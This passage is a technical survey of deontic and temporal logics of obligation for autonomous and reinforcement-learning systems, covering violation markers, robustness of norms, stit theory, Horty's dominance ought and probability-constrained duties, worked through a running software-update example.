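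Treating the update example this way requires splitting its first step in two, because each arrow can belong to only one agent. The system deploys or tests, and then the environment makes the update sound or faulty. If the objective is AG¬outage, a designer could forbid either the system's arrow to "deploy" or the environment's arrow from "deploy" to the outage. Either rule is effective and leaves every state with a legal arrow. But no agent bound by the rules controls the environment's arrow, and forbidding it makes deploying look safe by deleting the outage that makes it dangerous.

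The paper's notion of robustness exposes the difference, because it concerns what happens when only some agents comply. For a group C of agents, delete only the forbidden arrows that belong to the agents who comply. Then:

- C is sufficient if the objective is achieved whenever everyone in C complies, whatever the others do;
- C is necessary if the objective is achieved only when everyone in C complies.

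The update system can ensure by itself that a rule against deploying is followed. It cannot ensure this for a rule against the update turning out faulty, because that outcome also depends on the environment.

Ågotnes and colleagues use a larger example in which four people at a conference take turns claiming or releasing one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Person a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn. The objective is for each person to hold everything they need at once, again and again.

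Both a and b are necessary, since either could keep the printer forever. They are not sufficient, because c and d could each keep a scanner, leaving none for b. Adding either c or d makes the group sufficient. The paper defines resilience as the largest number of agents who can break the rules, whoever they are, without defeating the objective. Here it is zero, but it rises to one if a leaves the conference.

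Sufficiency has to cover larger groups as well as C itself, because extra compliance can defeat some objectives. If the aim is that some path leaves b forever without the full set of equipment, it is achieved when only b complies but not when a, b and c all do. This cannot happen with universal objectives, which concern all paths, since deleting more arrows never makes them false. The distinction has a large effect on how hard the questions are to answer by computer:

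| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is group C sufficient for a universal objective? | polynomial time |
| Is group C sufficient for an arbitrary CTL objective? | co-NP-complete |
| Is group C necessary for an arbitrary CTL objective? | co-NP-complete |
| Is every group of at least k agents sufficient? | co-NP-complete |
| Are there any rules for which group C is sufficient? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof that C is not sufficient is one group that includes C and whose compliance does not achieve the objective. Finding such a group may be slow, since n agents form 2ⁿ groups. The hardness proof assigns one agent to each variable of a propositional formula, so that the groups correspond to the rows of its truth table. Designing the rules is a problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the next level up, because a designer must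 search for a set of rules and consider every group for each candidate.

Necessity is also easy to check for a universal objective. An agent is necessary exactly when the objective fails if only the other agents comply, so the test takes one check per agent. Many safety requirements, including AG¬outage, are universal, so the worst cases in the table need not arise. These results concern agents who only refrain from forbidden steps. Obligations about what an agent's choice guarantees need other model-checking algorithms.

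Robustness can also be measured by the number of failures rather than by who commits them. *Specifying Robustness* (McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues, 2013) extends CTL* with two operators for this purpose. "Obligatory A" means that A is true on every failure-free path, meaning one on which no later state carries the violation marker. "Robustly A" means that A is true on the present path and on every path that branches off from it with at most one new failure.

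In one example, a cat never eats in two successive hours, and its owner may forget to fill its bowl. If the owner always has a duty to have the bowl full by the next hour, the bowl will be full at feeding time even after one lapse. Every formula of the logic has an equivalent in CTL*, but each "robustly" nested inside another can make the translation exponentially longer.

### Deadlines

It is hard to mark a state as violating a duty to notify the operator eventually, because an agent breaks that duty only by never notifying, which cannot be established after any finite period of silence. If the duty has a deadline, the breach occurs at a definite state.

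King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, describes an operator from Jan Broersen and colleagues that combines SDL with CTL. O(A ≤ δ) means that A should become true no later than the deadline δ. If δ arrives first, the violation marker becomes true. Otherwise the duty persists from state to state until A is true. With V as the marker, we can write the condition in CTL as

¬E(¬A U (¬A ∧ δ ∧ ¬V)).

The formula is true when no path reaches the deadline with A still undone and no violation. This extends Anderson's idea over time, because failure necessarily brings a violation, but only once the deadline arrives. The formula also makes the duty persist. If it is true now and A is not, it must be true at every next state, because any path from a next state that missed the deadline without a violation would be part of a path from the current state that did the same. The formula is trivially true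 if A is already true or if δ can never arrive, so a model has to record separately whether anyone has imposed the duty.

In the running example, the system must notify the operator by the step after the outage. It does so on h2 but not on h3, where the violation marker becomes true at that step. If the rule allowed three steps, failing to notify the operator at the first would not yet be a violation, and the obligation would carry over to the second.

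King also distinguishes achievement obligations, which require a state of affairs to be reached by a deadline, from maintenance obligations, which require it to last until a deadline. A duty to keep a door locked is a maintenance obligation, so locking the door complies with the duty without ending it, and unlocking the door before the deadline violates it immediately. Castro's obligations concern only the next step, so a designer who wants an unmet duty to continue must add a formula such as "if a is obligatory and something else happens, a is still obligatory".

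A violation may or may not persist after a missed deadline. In a system by Frank Dignum and Kuiper that King describes, it persists until someone repairs it, for example by paying a fine. Guido Governatori has argued that temporal logic is unsuited to legal norms of this kind. His argument belongs with the rule-based view of obligation.

### One marker for each rule

At m1 the outage has already happened, so d is false on both open histories and everything becomes obligatory, as with the fixed set. The axiom ◇d was supposed to rule this out, but the outage makes the axiom false. Because d is a single marker for the whole history, it can show that something went wrong but cannot show whether anything else goes wrong afterward.

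One remedy is to count only violations still to come, as McCabe-Dansted and colleagues do. This ignores any marker at the present state, so from m1 the history h2 is failure-free and h3 is not, and the system ought to notify. Deleting forbidden arrows has the same effect, because it removes the arrow to silence and keeps the arrow to notification. Both methods work only if the system can continue without another violation. If every further minute of downtime counts as a new breach and repairs take an hour, no failure-free path exists.

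The other remedy is to give each rule its own marker. Let d₁ mean that the history contains no outage, and d₂ that the system notifies its operator at the step after any outage. Each rule then has its own version of the reduction, with OᵢA short for □(dᵢ → A). At m1, d₁ is impossible, so O₁ makes everything obligatory and we should disregard it. But d₂ is still true on h2, and only there, so O₂ requires the system to notify and does not require silence. The breach of the first rule is still marked, but it doesn't affect the second. King describes a related proposal by Davide Grossi, in which violations belong to contexts, so an act can be a violation in one context but not in another.

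Castro uses several markers, v₁, v₂ and so on, each true when a particular violation has occurred, and requires that an allowed action never make a new one true. At m1, v₁ is true and v₂ is false. Staying silent would make v₂ true, so it is not allowed. Notifying adds no violation. If the designer declares it allowed, it is obligatory, because the only alternative is forbidden. This condition compares sets of broken rules by inclusion instead of counting them. It also handles the long repair, since downtime that leaves v₁ true makes no other marker true.

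Markers can also record how bad a breach is. Castro adapts a classic problem, in which philosophers at a round table share forks with their neighbours, so that a philosopher may fall ill and leave with forks. Separate markers distinguish leaving with one fork from leaving with two, and Castro shows that taking one fork does not cause the undesirable blocking that taking two can.

Castro's condition leaves two gaps. First, once v₁ is true, a second outage makes no new marker true, so the condition does not forbid it. To prevent repeated breaches, the designer needs a marker for each occasion or a further rule. Second, sometimes every available action breaks a rule that has not yet been broken. Suppose a third rule forbids sending the operator any message that contains customers' data, and the only possible notice of the outage contains some. Notifying would then break the third rule and silence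 would break the second, so the condition allows neither. The markers show which rule each option breaks, but choosing between the options requires some ranking of the rules.

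## Obligation as what an agent's undominated choices guarantee

Violation markers and rankings both assess whole histories, but an agent can rarely choose a whole history. The update system can choose to deploy, but it does not control whether h1 or h2 follows. Stit theory (short for "sees to it that") adds to the tree the choices available to each agent at each moment. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the theory in 1988, and Horty later used it to define what agents ought to do.

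### Actions as sets of histories

In stit theory, an action is the set of histories it leaves open. Each history through a moment belongs to exactly one of the actions available to the agent at that moment. The agent can choose an action but not which of its histories occurs. At m0 the update system has two actions, deploying (h1, h2, h3) and testing (h4, h5). At m1 it can notify (h2) or stay silent (h3).

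An action in this sense is a particular event. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, gives the example of Alice picking the ace of spades that lies on the table at that moment, as opposed to the repeatable type of action "pick an ace". Stit theory imposes two conditions on actions:

- No choice between undivided histories: if two histories share a later moment, they belong to the same action of every agent now. Since h2 and h3 both run through m1, nothing the system does at m0 can separate them. It cannot yet choose to notify.
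- Independence of agents: for any selection of one available action per agent, at least one history belongs to all of them. No agent can therefore remove an option from another agent who is choosing at the same moment.

To apply independence to the example, we can treat the environment as a second agent that makes the update sound or faulty. Each combination of actions then leaves at least one history open:

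| | Environment: sound | Environment: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| System: deploy | h1 (value 10) | h2 (1), h3 (0) |
| System: test | h4 (6) | h5 (5) |

### Seeing to it that something happens

The simplest stit operator is the Chellas stit, named after Brian Chellas. "Agent i sees to it that A", written [i]A, is true at a moment m on a history h if and only if A is true at m on every history in the action that i performs at m on h. On h4, the system sees to it that there will be no outage. There is no outage on h1 either, but the system does not see to that, because the action it performs there, deploying, also contains h2 and h3.

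Under this definition, every agent sees to it that two and two make four. The deliberative stit excludes such cases by also requiring that A not be settled, so that the agent's choice could have left A false. Each operator can be defined from the other using "settled", and Horty mostly uses the Chellas stit. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which applies his theory to machines, also uses the Chellas stit because its logic is simpler. An agent i can see to it that A if ◇[i]A is true, meaning it is possible that i sees to it that A.

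Both operators require a guarantee, which is sometimes too strong a requirement. In *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's 2001 book of the same title, McNamara imagines someone who fires a gun at you and hits you. If a gust of wind could have knocked the bullet off course, the shooter's choice did not guarantee the hit, so the shooter did not see to it that you were hit. McNamara remarks that this "smacks of getting away with murder".

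The same problem arises for the rule "cause no outage". Deploying leaves h1 open, so the system does not see to it at m0, on any history including h3, that there will be an outage. If a designer translates the rule as "the system must not see to it that there is an outage", the system cannot break it at m0. The translation "the system must see to it that there is no outage" does constrain the system, because only testing satisfies it. For questions of responsibility, Canavotto adds causal tests to stit logic, such as whether the result would have occurred without the action.

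### The gambling problem

The obvious way to define an agent's duties is to put the stit operator inside the "ought" of best futures. "I ought to do A" then means "it ought to be that I see to it that A", which is true when I see to it that A on all the best open histories. Horty calls this the Meinong–Chisholm analysis.

Horty defends the analysis against an objection from Peter Geach. Geach points out that Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so if one ought to be the case, so ought the other, and Fred's duty to dance with Ginger would automatically give Ginger a duty to dance with Fred. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" mean different things, and neither is equivalent to "they dance". McNamara finds the reply odd, because dancing together takes two people and it is hard to see how Fred's choice alone could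 guarantee it.

Horty's own objection is the gambling problem. I have $5 and can keep it or bet it on the toss of a coin. If I win I have $10, and if I lose I have nothing. Only money matters. In the best history I bet and win, so it ought to be that I see to it that I bet. The analysis therefore makes betting a duty, although I could lose everything and cannot influence the coin. The conclusion would be the same even if the chance of winning were one in a million. *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, works through a similar case and derives another odd result. It ought to be that the agent wins, but it also ought to be that she does not see to it that she wins, since no choice of hers guarantees a win.

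Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, another review of the book, objects that the example counts only the gambler's money. If the bookmaker's money matters equally, every outcome has the same total value, so no history is best and the problem does not arise. Bartha suggests a version that avoids this objection, in which someone must decide whether to ban research that could bring everyone cheap energy or lead to a nuclear disaster. The best history includes the research, but that alone does not create a duty to allow it.

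### Dominance

Horty's solution is to compare actions instead of histories. One set of histories is at least as good as another if every history in it is at least as good as every history in the other. Neither betting (10 or 0) nor keeping the money (5) is at least as good as the other by this standard.

Applied directly to actions, the standard is too strict. In an example from the Bochum notes, a student decides whether to study or slack while an administrator decides who will set the exam. Suppose the values are as follows:

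| | Tough examiner | Easy examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 5 | 9 |
| Slack | 2 | 7 |

Slacking can lead to 7 and studying to only 5, so studying is not at least as good as slacking overall. Yet studying is better with either examiner, and the student has no influence over which one it will be. This is called sure-thing reasoning, and Horty builds it into the definition of the dominance ought:

1. The states that agent i faces at a moment are the possible combinations of actions by all the other agents.
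2. Action K′ weakly dominates action K if, in every state, the histories that K′ leaves open are at least as good as those that K leaves open.
3. K′ strongly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
4. An action is undominated, or optimal, if no available action strongly dominates it.
5. Agent i ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[i]A, if and only if A is true on every history in every undominated action.

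Permission is the dual of obligation. A is permissible for i if i has no obligation to see to it that A is false, which means at least one undominated action leaves open a history where A is true.

Step 5 works when the agent has finitely many actions. If a system must name a number and higher numbers are always better, every action is dominated. Horty's general clause covers this case by making A obligatory if every action that fails to guarantee A is strongly dominated by some action K, where K and every action that weakly dominates K guarantee A. The system therefore ought to name a number above 1,000, and the same holds for any other bound, although no particular number is right.

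The states must not depend on the agent's choice. The Bochum notes take an example from Horty in which a student gets 4 for studying and passing, 0 for studying and failing, 6 for slacking and passing, and 2 for slacking and failing. If passing and failing were states, slacking would dominate, but this ignores that studying makes passing more likely. Horty avoids this mistake by counting only the simultaneous choices of other agents as states. The drawback is that a coin toss or a hardware fault counts only if the modeller treats it as an agent's choice, as we did with the environment.

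### The logic of the dominance ought

The dominance ought obeys all the principles of SDL, and an agent can see to whatever it ought to see to. The duties of different agents never conflict either. If one agent ought to see to it that A is true and another that A is false, each would have an action that guarantees its result. By independence, some history belongs to both actions, so A would be both true and false on that history.

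Neither kind of "ought" entails the other. In the gambling case, it ought to be that I bet, but I have no dominance duty to bet. Conversely, suppose one action yields 10 in one state and 0 in another, while a second yields 10 and 5 in the same states. The second dominates, so I ought to choose it. But the first is also part of a best history, so it is false that it ought to be that I choose the second.

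The definition extends to groups by treating a joint action as a single choice, and groups can have duties that their members lack. In one of the Bochum exercises, Rick and Morty can each invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing, and the party is best if both guests come. Each ought to invite A or B, since doing nothing is dominated, but neither has a duty to invite a particular guest. As a group, they ought to see to it that both guests are invited. They can therefore fulfil their individual duties but fail in their group duty, for example by both inviting A.

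All agents in these models share one set of values, but *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) points out that their duties still differ because their choices do. Bartha thinks the main limitation of Horty's book is perhaps its emphasis on utilitarian ethics. He argues that giving each history a single value for everyone makes sense only within utilitarianism and leaves no room for conflicts between individual and collective interests, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He proposes letting the values vary from agent to agent.

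### How a defender of best futures can answer

Someone who defines obligation by the best futures can accept that it ought to be that I bet, but deny that this is advice. On this reading, the claim means only that the best outcome is one in which I bet. Horty keeps an "ought" of this kind alongside the dominance "ought". But Thomason wanted "ought" to guide people who are deciding what to do, and anyone who answers this way gives up that use.

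McNamara suggests another reply, which is to reject the argument's principle that whatever is necessary for what ought to be also ought to be. By this principle, if I ought to win and cannot win without betting, then I ought to bet. Many philosophers reject the principle because of puzzles such as Ross's letter. However, it is valid when "ought" means "true on all the best histories", so a defender who rejects it must also replace that definition.

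Requiring outcomes to be good enough, rather than best, removes the duty to bet only at some thresholds. If $5 is good enough, I may bet or not. If the threshold is $6, only the winning history meets it, so I still have a duty to bet.

The most promising reply keeps the idea of acceptable histories but requires that if one history in an action is acceptable, all the others in that action are too. According to *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, if every moment also has at least one acceptable history and all acceptable histories are open, the resulting logic is the same as that of the dominance ought. The gambling problem is therefore an objection to ranking histories one at a time, and obligation can still be defined as truth on all acceptable histories. A defender of this definition still needs a way to decide which actions are acceptable, such as dominance.

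### What the update system ought to do

At m0, deploying is better if the update is sound (10 against 6), and testing is better if it is faulty (5 against 1 or 0). Both actions are therefore undominated, and the system may do either. Only what both guarantee is obligatory. Since the two actions together include every open history, the system's obligations are exactly what is already settled, such as that it will deploy or test. It has no obligation to avoid an outage, even though it could do so by testing.

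At m1, notifying yields 1 and silence 0. Notifying dominates, so the system ought to notify. The earlier breach causes no difficulty, because the comparison involves only the actions still available.

The system does not, however, have this duty in advance. Horty also defines a conditional ought, which compares actions after setting aside the histories where the condition is false. Given an outage, only h2 and h3 remain at m0. Both belong to deploying, which does not guarantee notification. By contrast, the best-futures view makes notification obligatory at m0 given an outage, because it can select h2 whether or not any present choice guarantees that history.

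Comparing plans instead of single actions would restore the advance duty. "Deploy, and notify if there is an outage" yields 10 or 1, while "deploy, and stay silent" yields 10 or 0, so the first plan dominates the second. The plan to test yields 6 or 5 and is also undominated. Both undominated plans ensure that any outage is followed by a notification. Horty's book ends by sketching a theory of such sequences of choices, but the basic dominance ought applies to one choice at a time.

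The verdict at m0 may be properly cautious, or it may show that the theory yields too few duties. In the verdict's favour, the example gives no probability for a faulty update, so it is unclear how to weigh a gain of 4 against a loss of 4 or 5. Dominance also sets a minimum, because with finitely many actions, any principle that selects only undominated ones preserves every dominance duty and may add others. Comparing worst cases adds a duty to test, since testing guarantees at least 5. Maximising expected value may favour either action, depending on the probability of a fault.

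The verdict does not depend on how bad the outage is. If h2 and h3 were each worth minus one million, deploying would still be better when the update is sound, so it would remain undominated. Testing becomes a duty only if deploying a sound update has no advantage. McNamara raises the same difficulty with an everyday example. You are obliged to keep an appointment that you can reach only by driving, but at any junction another driver could run a red light and kill you. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, so on the dominance account you have no duty to keep the appointment. McNamara concludes that there will be "far too few dominance oughts", and that people must routinely rely on more than dominance even when they have no numerical probabilities. He accepts that Horty may be right about what would be reasonable if we had nothing else to go on.

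### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

The dominance ought implies ability, which is only one meaning of "can". *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can* distinguishes ten readings from the philosophical literature and determines which properties a model needs for each to hold. Its models have a set of ideal worlds for each agent and moment, and "it ought to be the case for agent i that A", written OᵢA, means that A is true at all of i's ideal worlds. These worlds need not be open at the present moment. The paper considers four further conditions:

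- existence: there is at least one ideal world;
- openness: every ideal world is open at the present moment;
- closure: if a world is ideal, so is every other world that the same choice by i leaves open;
- ideal choice: there is at least one choice by i whose worlds are all ideal.

The table gives the weakest conditions under which the paper derives each reading.

| If i ought to bring about A, then … | Formula | Conditions |
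|---|---|---|
| A is logically possible (duties are consistent) | ¬Oᵢ¬A | existence |
| A is actually possible | ◇A | existence, openness |
| i is able to ensure A | ◇[i]A | openness, ideal choice |
| the duty can be violated | ◇¬A | none |
| i can refrain from ensuring A | ◇[i]¬[i]A | none |
| A could turn out either way | ◇A and ◇¬A | existence, openness |
| i can ensure A, and A could be false | ◇[i]A and ◇¬A | openness, ideal choice |
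| i has control over A | ◇[i]A and ◇[i]¬A | openness, ideal choice |
| A ought to be possible | Oᵢ◇A | none |
| i ought to be able to ensure A | Oᵢ◇[i]A | closure |

Logical possibility, actual possibility and ability are different. If I am tied to a chair, my opening the window is logically possible but not actually possible. A lunar eclipse is actually possible, but nobody can bring one about. A duty to keep a window open can be violated when a gust of wind closes it, even if the agent did not choose to close it.

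Logical truths are obligatory in all these models and can never be false, so the five readings from "the duty can be violated" to "i has control over A" fail for ordinary obligations. The paper therefore applies these readings only to duties that can be violated or, for control, that the agent can choose to violate. Two of the readings then need no conditions because the restriction already contains what they require. The paper acknowledges that this solution may look ad hoc.

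A duty to avoid an outage at m0 would satisfy every reading in the table down to "i can ensure A, and A could be false", because testing ensures no outage and deploying leaves one possible. It would fail the test of control, since neither action guarantees an outage. If duties require control, then the system cannot have a duty to avoid an outage. That requirement seems too strong for safety rules, which often concern risks that an agent can eliminate but cannot turn into certainties.

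The paper's results show which readings commit us to others. Ability implies actual possibility, which implies logical possibility. But the reading that agents ought to be able to fulfil their duties is independent of all three, because ideal worlds in which they have the ability need not be open now. Models of the dominance ought satisfy all four conditions, so anyone who accepts the dominance ought is committed to all ten readings, subject to the restriction on violable duties. McNamara doubts that any such principle applies to what ought to be, as opposed to what someone ought to do. He writes that it is settled that some children will die of starvation, but that this ought not to be the case.

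### Duties that change at the next moment

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) drops the numerical values and adds temporal operators. Each history in its models is a sequence of stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two histories belong to the same moment at stage t if they have been identical up to then. At every moment, each agent has available actions, and the model labels at least one of them as allowed. OᵢA is true if A is true on every history that i's allowed actions leave open. The agents' choices are independent and cannot separate undivided histories.

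This form of obligation resembles the forbidden arrows of Ågotnes and colleagues. If a designer labels testing as the only allowed action at m0, the system ought to see to it that there is no outage. The designer must supply these labels, whereas Horty's theory derives the undominated actions from values.

The language combines "settled" (□), the Chellas stit for each agent and for all agents acting together, obligation for each agent, "next" (X) and "until" (U). Three of the axioms show how these fit together:

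- OᵢA → Oᵢ[i]A: whatever ought to be the case for an agent, the agent ought to see to.
- OᵢA → □OᵢA: what an agent ought to do now does not depend on what anyone chooses now.
- [Agt]XA → X□A: if the joint action of all agents guarantees that A will be true next, then A will be settled next.

Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are sound and complete, so a formula is provable exactly when it is true at every stage of every history in every model. To prove completeness, they take a formula that the axioms do not refute and construct a model in which it is true. They start from a very large model built from consistent sets of formulas, merge the points that agree on the relevant formulas, and convert the result into histories with numbered stages. The merging leaves finitely many points, so the logic is also decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid.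 The algorithm may still take very long, since the satisfiability problem for a similar logic without the operator for joint action is complete for doubly exponential time.

The logic is partly meant to represent the legal relations described by the jurist Wesley Hohfeld. If a has a claim that b should issue a public apology, then b has a duty to a to issue one, and both are written O_b[b]p, where p is the proposition that b apologises. A power is an ability to change such relations. For example, the owner of a phone can end another person's duty not to sell it by giving that person the phone.

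Present duties do not depend on present choices, so nobody can change them at the same moment. Rong and Ding therefore represent agent a's power to bring about A as ◇[a]XA, meaning that a has a choice that guarantees A at the next moment. If b offers to sell a phone and agent a can accept, then a has the power to bring it about that, at the next moment, a ought to pay and b ought to hand over the phone. Neither duty exists before a accepts. Formulas for longer-lasting duties use "until", as when a borrower ought to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid.

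In the update example, suppose notifying is the only allowed action at m1. At m0, the system alone lacks the power to place itself under a duty to notify, because deploying leaves open h1, on which there is no outage. The system and the environment together have this power, because deploying a faulty update leads to m1.

Rong and Ding acknowledge two weaknesses in their definition. The choice of "next" is partly arbitrary, because being able to change someone's duties in two steps may also be a power. More seriously, ◇ expresses physical possibility, while Hohfeld distinguished the legal power to produce a result by an act from the physical power to perform the act. They propose □G([a]A → XB) as an alternative, meaning that whenever a does A, the legal position B follows at the next moment. This requires reading □ more broadly than "on every open history". Otherwise the formula would be trivially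 true of any act that a could never perform, and a would have the power to bring about every legal position through such an act.

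## Obligation as what the highest expected value requires

The dominance ought permits the update system to deploy however likely a fault is, because its comparison of actions does not depend on how probable their outcomes are. On a stronger view, an agent ought to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the action's histories, weighted by their probabilities.

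*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) illustrates the need for likelihoods with the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, and blocking the wrong one kills everyone. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner dies. In the best history the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in, but they cannot tell which one that is. No option is at least as good as another in both cases, so dominance reasoning allows all three. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. Expected value therefore requires the rescuers to leave both shafts open, even though blocking the right shaft would certainly save one more miner.

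In *Decisions in Branching Time*, Bartha (2014) regards Horty's kind of deontic logic as a "proto-decision theory", a framework in which one can define stronger oughts, including one for decisions with known probabilities.

### The quality of an action

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, developed a stit logic of this kind for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. The logic is called Expected Act Utilitarianism, or EAU. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the quality Q(K) of an action K by working backwards through the tree:

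1. If no later choice affects the outcome, Q(K) is the sum, over the histories in K, of each history's value times its probability given K.
2. Otherwise, Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | K) · max Q(K′), where m′ ranges over the moments that can follow K, and K′ over the actions available at m′.
3. An action is optimal if no available action has a higher quality.

The expected ought then has the same form as the dominance ought. An agent ought to see to it that A if A is true on every history in every optimal action.

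Let p be the chance that the update is sound. At m1, notifying has quality 1 and silence has quality 0, so reaching m1 is worth 1. Deploying is therefore worth 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p. Testing is worth 6p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + p. The two are equal when 8p = 4, or p = 0.5. Below 0.5 the system ought to test, above 0.5 it ought to deploy, and at exactly 0.5 it may do either.

Unlike dominance, this rule takes into account how bad an outage is. If h2 and h3 were each worth minus one million, the system would have to test unless p exceeded about 0.999996. The rule can also account for McNamara's duty to drive to an appointment, if the risk of a fatal crash is small enough.

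Probabilities can also depend on the action, which removes a difficulty about what counts as an independent state. Horty's student gets 4 for studying if he passes and 0 if he fails, and 6 or 2 for slacking. If studying raises the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected value of studying is 3.6 and that of slacking is 2.8, so the student ought to study.

The rule needs real probabilities, and counting possibilities is a poor substitute. Cignarale gives equal weight to every world the agent considers possible after an action, and leaves unequal probabilities to future work. If the worlds are the five histories of the running example, deploying averages 11/3 and testing averages 5.5, so the system ought to test. But if the modeller omits h3 because the system never stays silent, both actions average 5.5 and there is no duty to test, even though the update itself is the same.

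Step 2 of the definition of quality also assumes that the system will choose well later. If it would stay silent after an outage, deploying is worth only 10p, which exceeds the value of testing when p is above 5/9. When p is between 0.5 and 5/9, the duty to deploy depends on the assumption that the system will notify its operator. Thomason's advice not to treat one's own probable failures as fixed supports this assumption, but an engineer who knows that the notification code is broken has good reason to reject it.

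Bartha proposes a more cautious comparison for cases in which an outcome has no single value. One action is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high whatever values the outcomes turn out to have. The expected value of deploying then ranges from 10p to 1 + 9p. By this standard, the system must test when p is at most 0.5, must deploy when p is at least 5/9, and may do either in between.

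### Duties with probabilities in them

In EAU, an agent can be obliged to ensure that a probability statement, written in PCTL, holds. Makarova and Abbas give the example of a duty to have at least a 0.5 probability of reaching a goal without falling into a pit. They concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a wider study of what is acceptable.

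If the content of an obligation could not include probabilities, many safety duties would disappear. For example, a drone in a high wind ought to stay away from a playground. It can try to move in four directions. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 and carries the drone in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Near the playground, no action guarantees that the drone will stay away, so it cannot have a duty to guarantee this. It can still have a duty to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, written P≥0.75[G¬playground].

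Whether the drone fulfils this duty depends on its whole policy, because two policies can start with the same move but differ in how likely they are to keep the drone out of the playground. If each move beside the playground fence carries a 0.1 chance of the drone being blown over it, a policy with two such moves keeps the drone out with probability 0.81, and a policy with three does so with probability 0.729.

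The strategic ought applies to whole policies. An agent strategically ought to ensure A if A is true under every optimal policy. Once a policy is fixed, the system becomes a Markov chain, in which every PCTL formula is either true or false.

This also restores the advance duty that the basic dominance ought could not express. At p = 0.9, deploying is the only optimal action at m0, but h3 remains possible after it, so the single-step expected ought does not require the system at m0 to notify its operator of an outage. The only optimal policy is to deploy and to notify the operator if there is an outage. The system therefore has a strategic duty at m0 to notify its operator of any outage. It also has a strategic duty to keep the probability of an outage down to 0.1, but not to prevent an outage altogether.

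### From a Markov decision process to a tree

Engineers of learning agents usually start with an MDP, which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards but no moments or histories. The translation that Makarova and Abbas use unfolds the MDP into a tree, just as one unfolds any transition system, and turns the tree into a stit model as follows:

- Each action available in a state becomes a set of histories through the corresponding moment, namely those that can follow the action.
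- Each moment keeps the labels of its state, and each branch keeps its transition probability.
- The rewards along a history determine the history's value. Usually this is a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ between 0 and 1.

An action is optimal in the resulting tree exactly when it is Bellman-optimal in the MDP, which means that taking it and then continuing as well as possible yields the highest expected discounted reward. To see why, take a moment m that the agent reaches after t steps in state s. All histories through m have the same past and so have already collected the same discounted reward, c. Let q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from s onwards if the agent takes action a and then acts optimally. If K is the set of histories that corresponds to a, then

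Q(K) = c + γᵗ · q(s, a).

Neither c nor γᵗ depends on the choice at m, and γᵗ is positive, so any action that maximises q also maximises Q. The two recursions also match, since q(s, a) equals the reward in s plus γ times the average, over the next states s′, of the highest q(s′, a′).

Histories in such a tree can be infinite, so there may be no last choice to work backwards from. But discounting makes choices matter less the later they come, so in practice the calculation can stop once the remaining differences are negligible.

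The translation lets engineers reason about obligations without constructing the tree. They can compute an optimal policy for the MDP, apply it to obtain a Markov chain, and check whether the PCTL formula holds in that chain. If there are several optimal policies, the formula is an obligation only if it holds under all of them.

### A limit on the chance of an outage

Suppose the operator adds a rule that the chance of an outage must not exceed 0.05, written P≥0.95[G¬outage]. At p = 0.9, deploying has a 0.1 chance of causing an outage, so the rule excludes it. The system must then test, which lowers the expected value from 9.1 to 5.9.

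| Chance p of a sound update | Deploy | Test | Verdict by expected value | Verdict within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 5.3 | must test | must test |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | may do either | must test |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 5.9 | must deploy | must test |
| 0.97 | 9.73 | 5.97 | must deploy | must deploy |

Lowering the value assigned to an outage can have the same effect as the limit, but the two methods can give different results when other values change. If an outage were worth −71 with a notice and −72 without one, instead of 1 and 0, the duty would switch at p = 0.95, just as it does under the limit. If a successful deployment then became worth 100, the system with the lower outage values would have to deploy whenever p exceeded about 0.45, because the larger benefit would outweigh the risk. The limit would still exclude deployment below 0.95, however large the benefit.

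The figure of 3.2 also depends on the system being unable to randomise. If it tosses a fair coin and deploys only on heads, the overall chance of an outage at p = 0.9 is exactly 0.05, and the expected value is 7.5. The rule then lowers the expected value by 1.6 instead of 3.2. But whenever the coin lands heads, the system deploys with a one-in-ten chance of an outage, which the operator probably did not intend. To prevent this, the operator could apply the limit to each deployment separately or, as Makarova and Abbas do, consider only policies that assign one definite action to each state.

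### Maximising reward under a constraint

In larger systems nobody can compare all the policies by hand. Makarova and Abbas adapt policy improvement, a standard method that repeatedly changes the action in one state whenever this increases the expected reward. Their version handles constraints of the form "with probability at least λ, A holds until B", which includes reaching a target:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the constraint.
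2. Go through the states in turn. In each state from which B is still reachable in the required way, keep only the actions that leave the probability of success from that state at λ or higher.
3. Among the actions kept, switch to the one with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
4. Stop when a complete pass through the states changes nothing.

Their theorem is that this process ends in a local optimum, a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no permissible change in a single state can improve. They argue that the process must end because every change increases the reward while keeping the constraint satisfied, and there are only finitely many policies.

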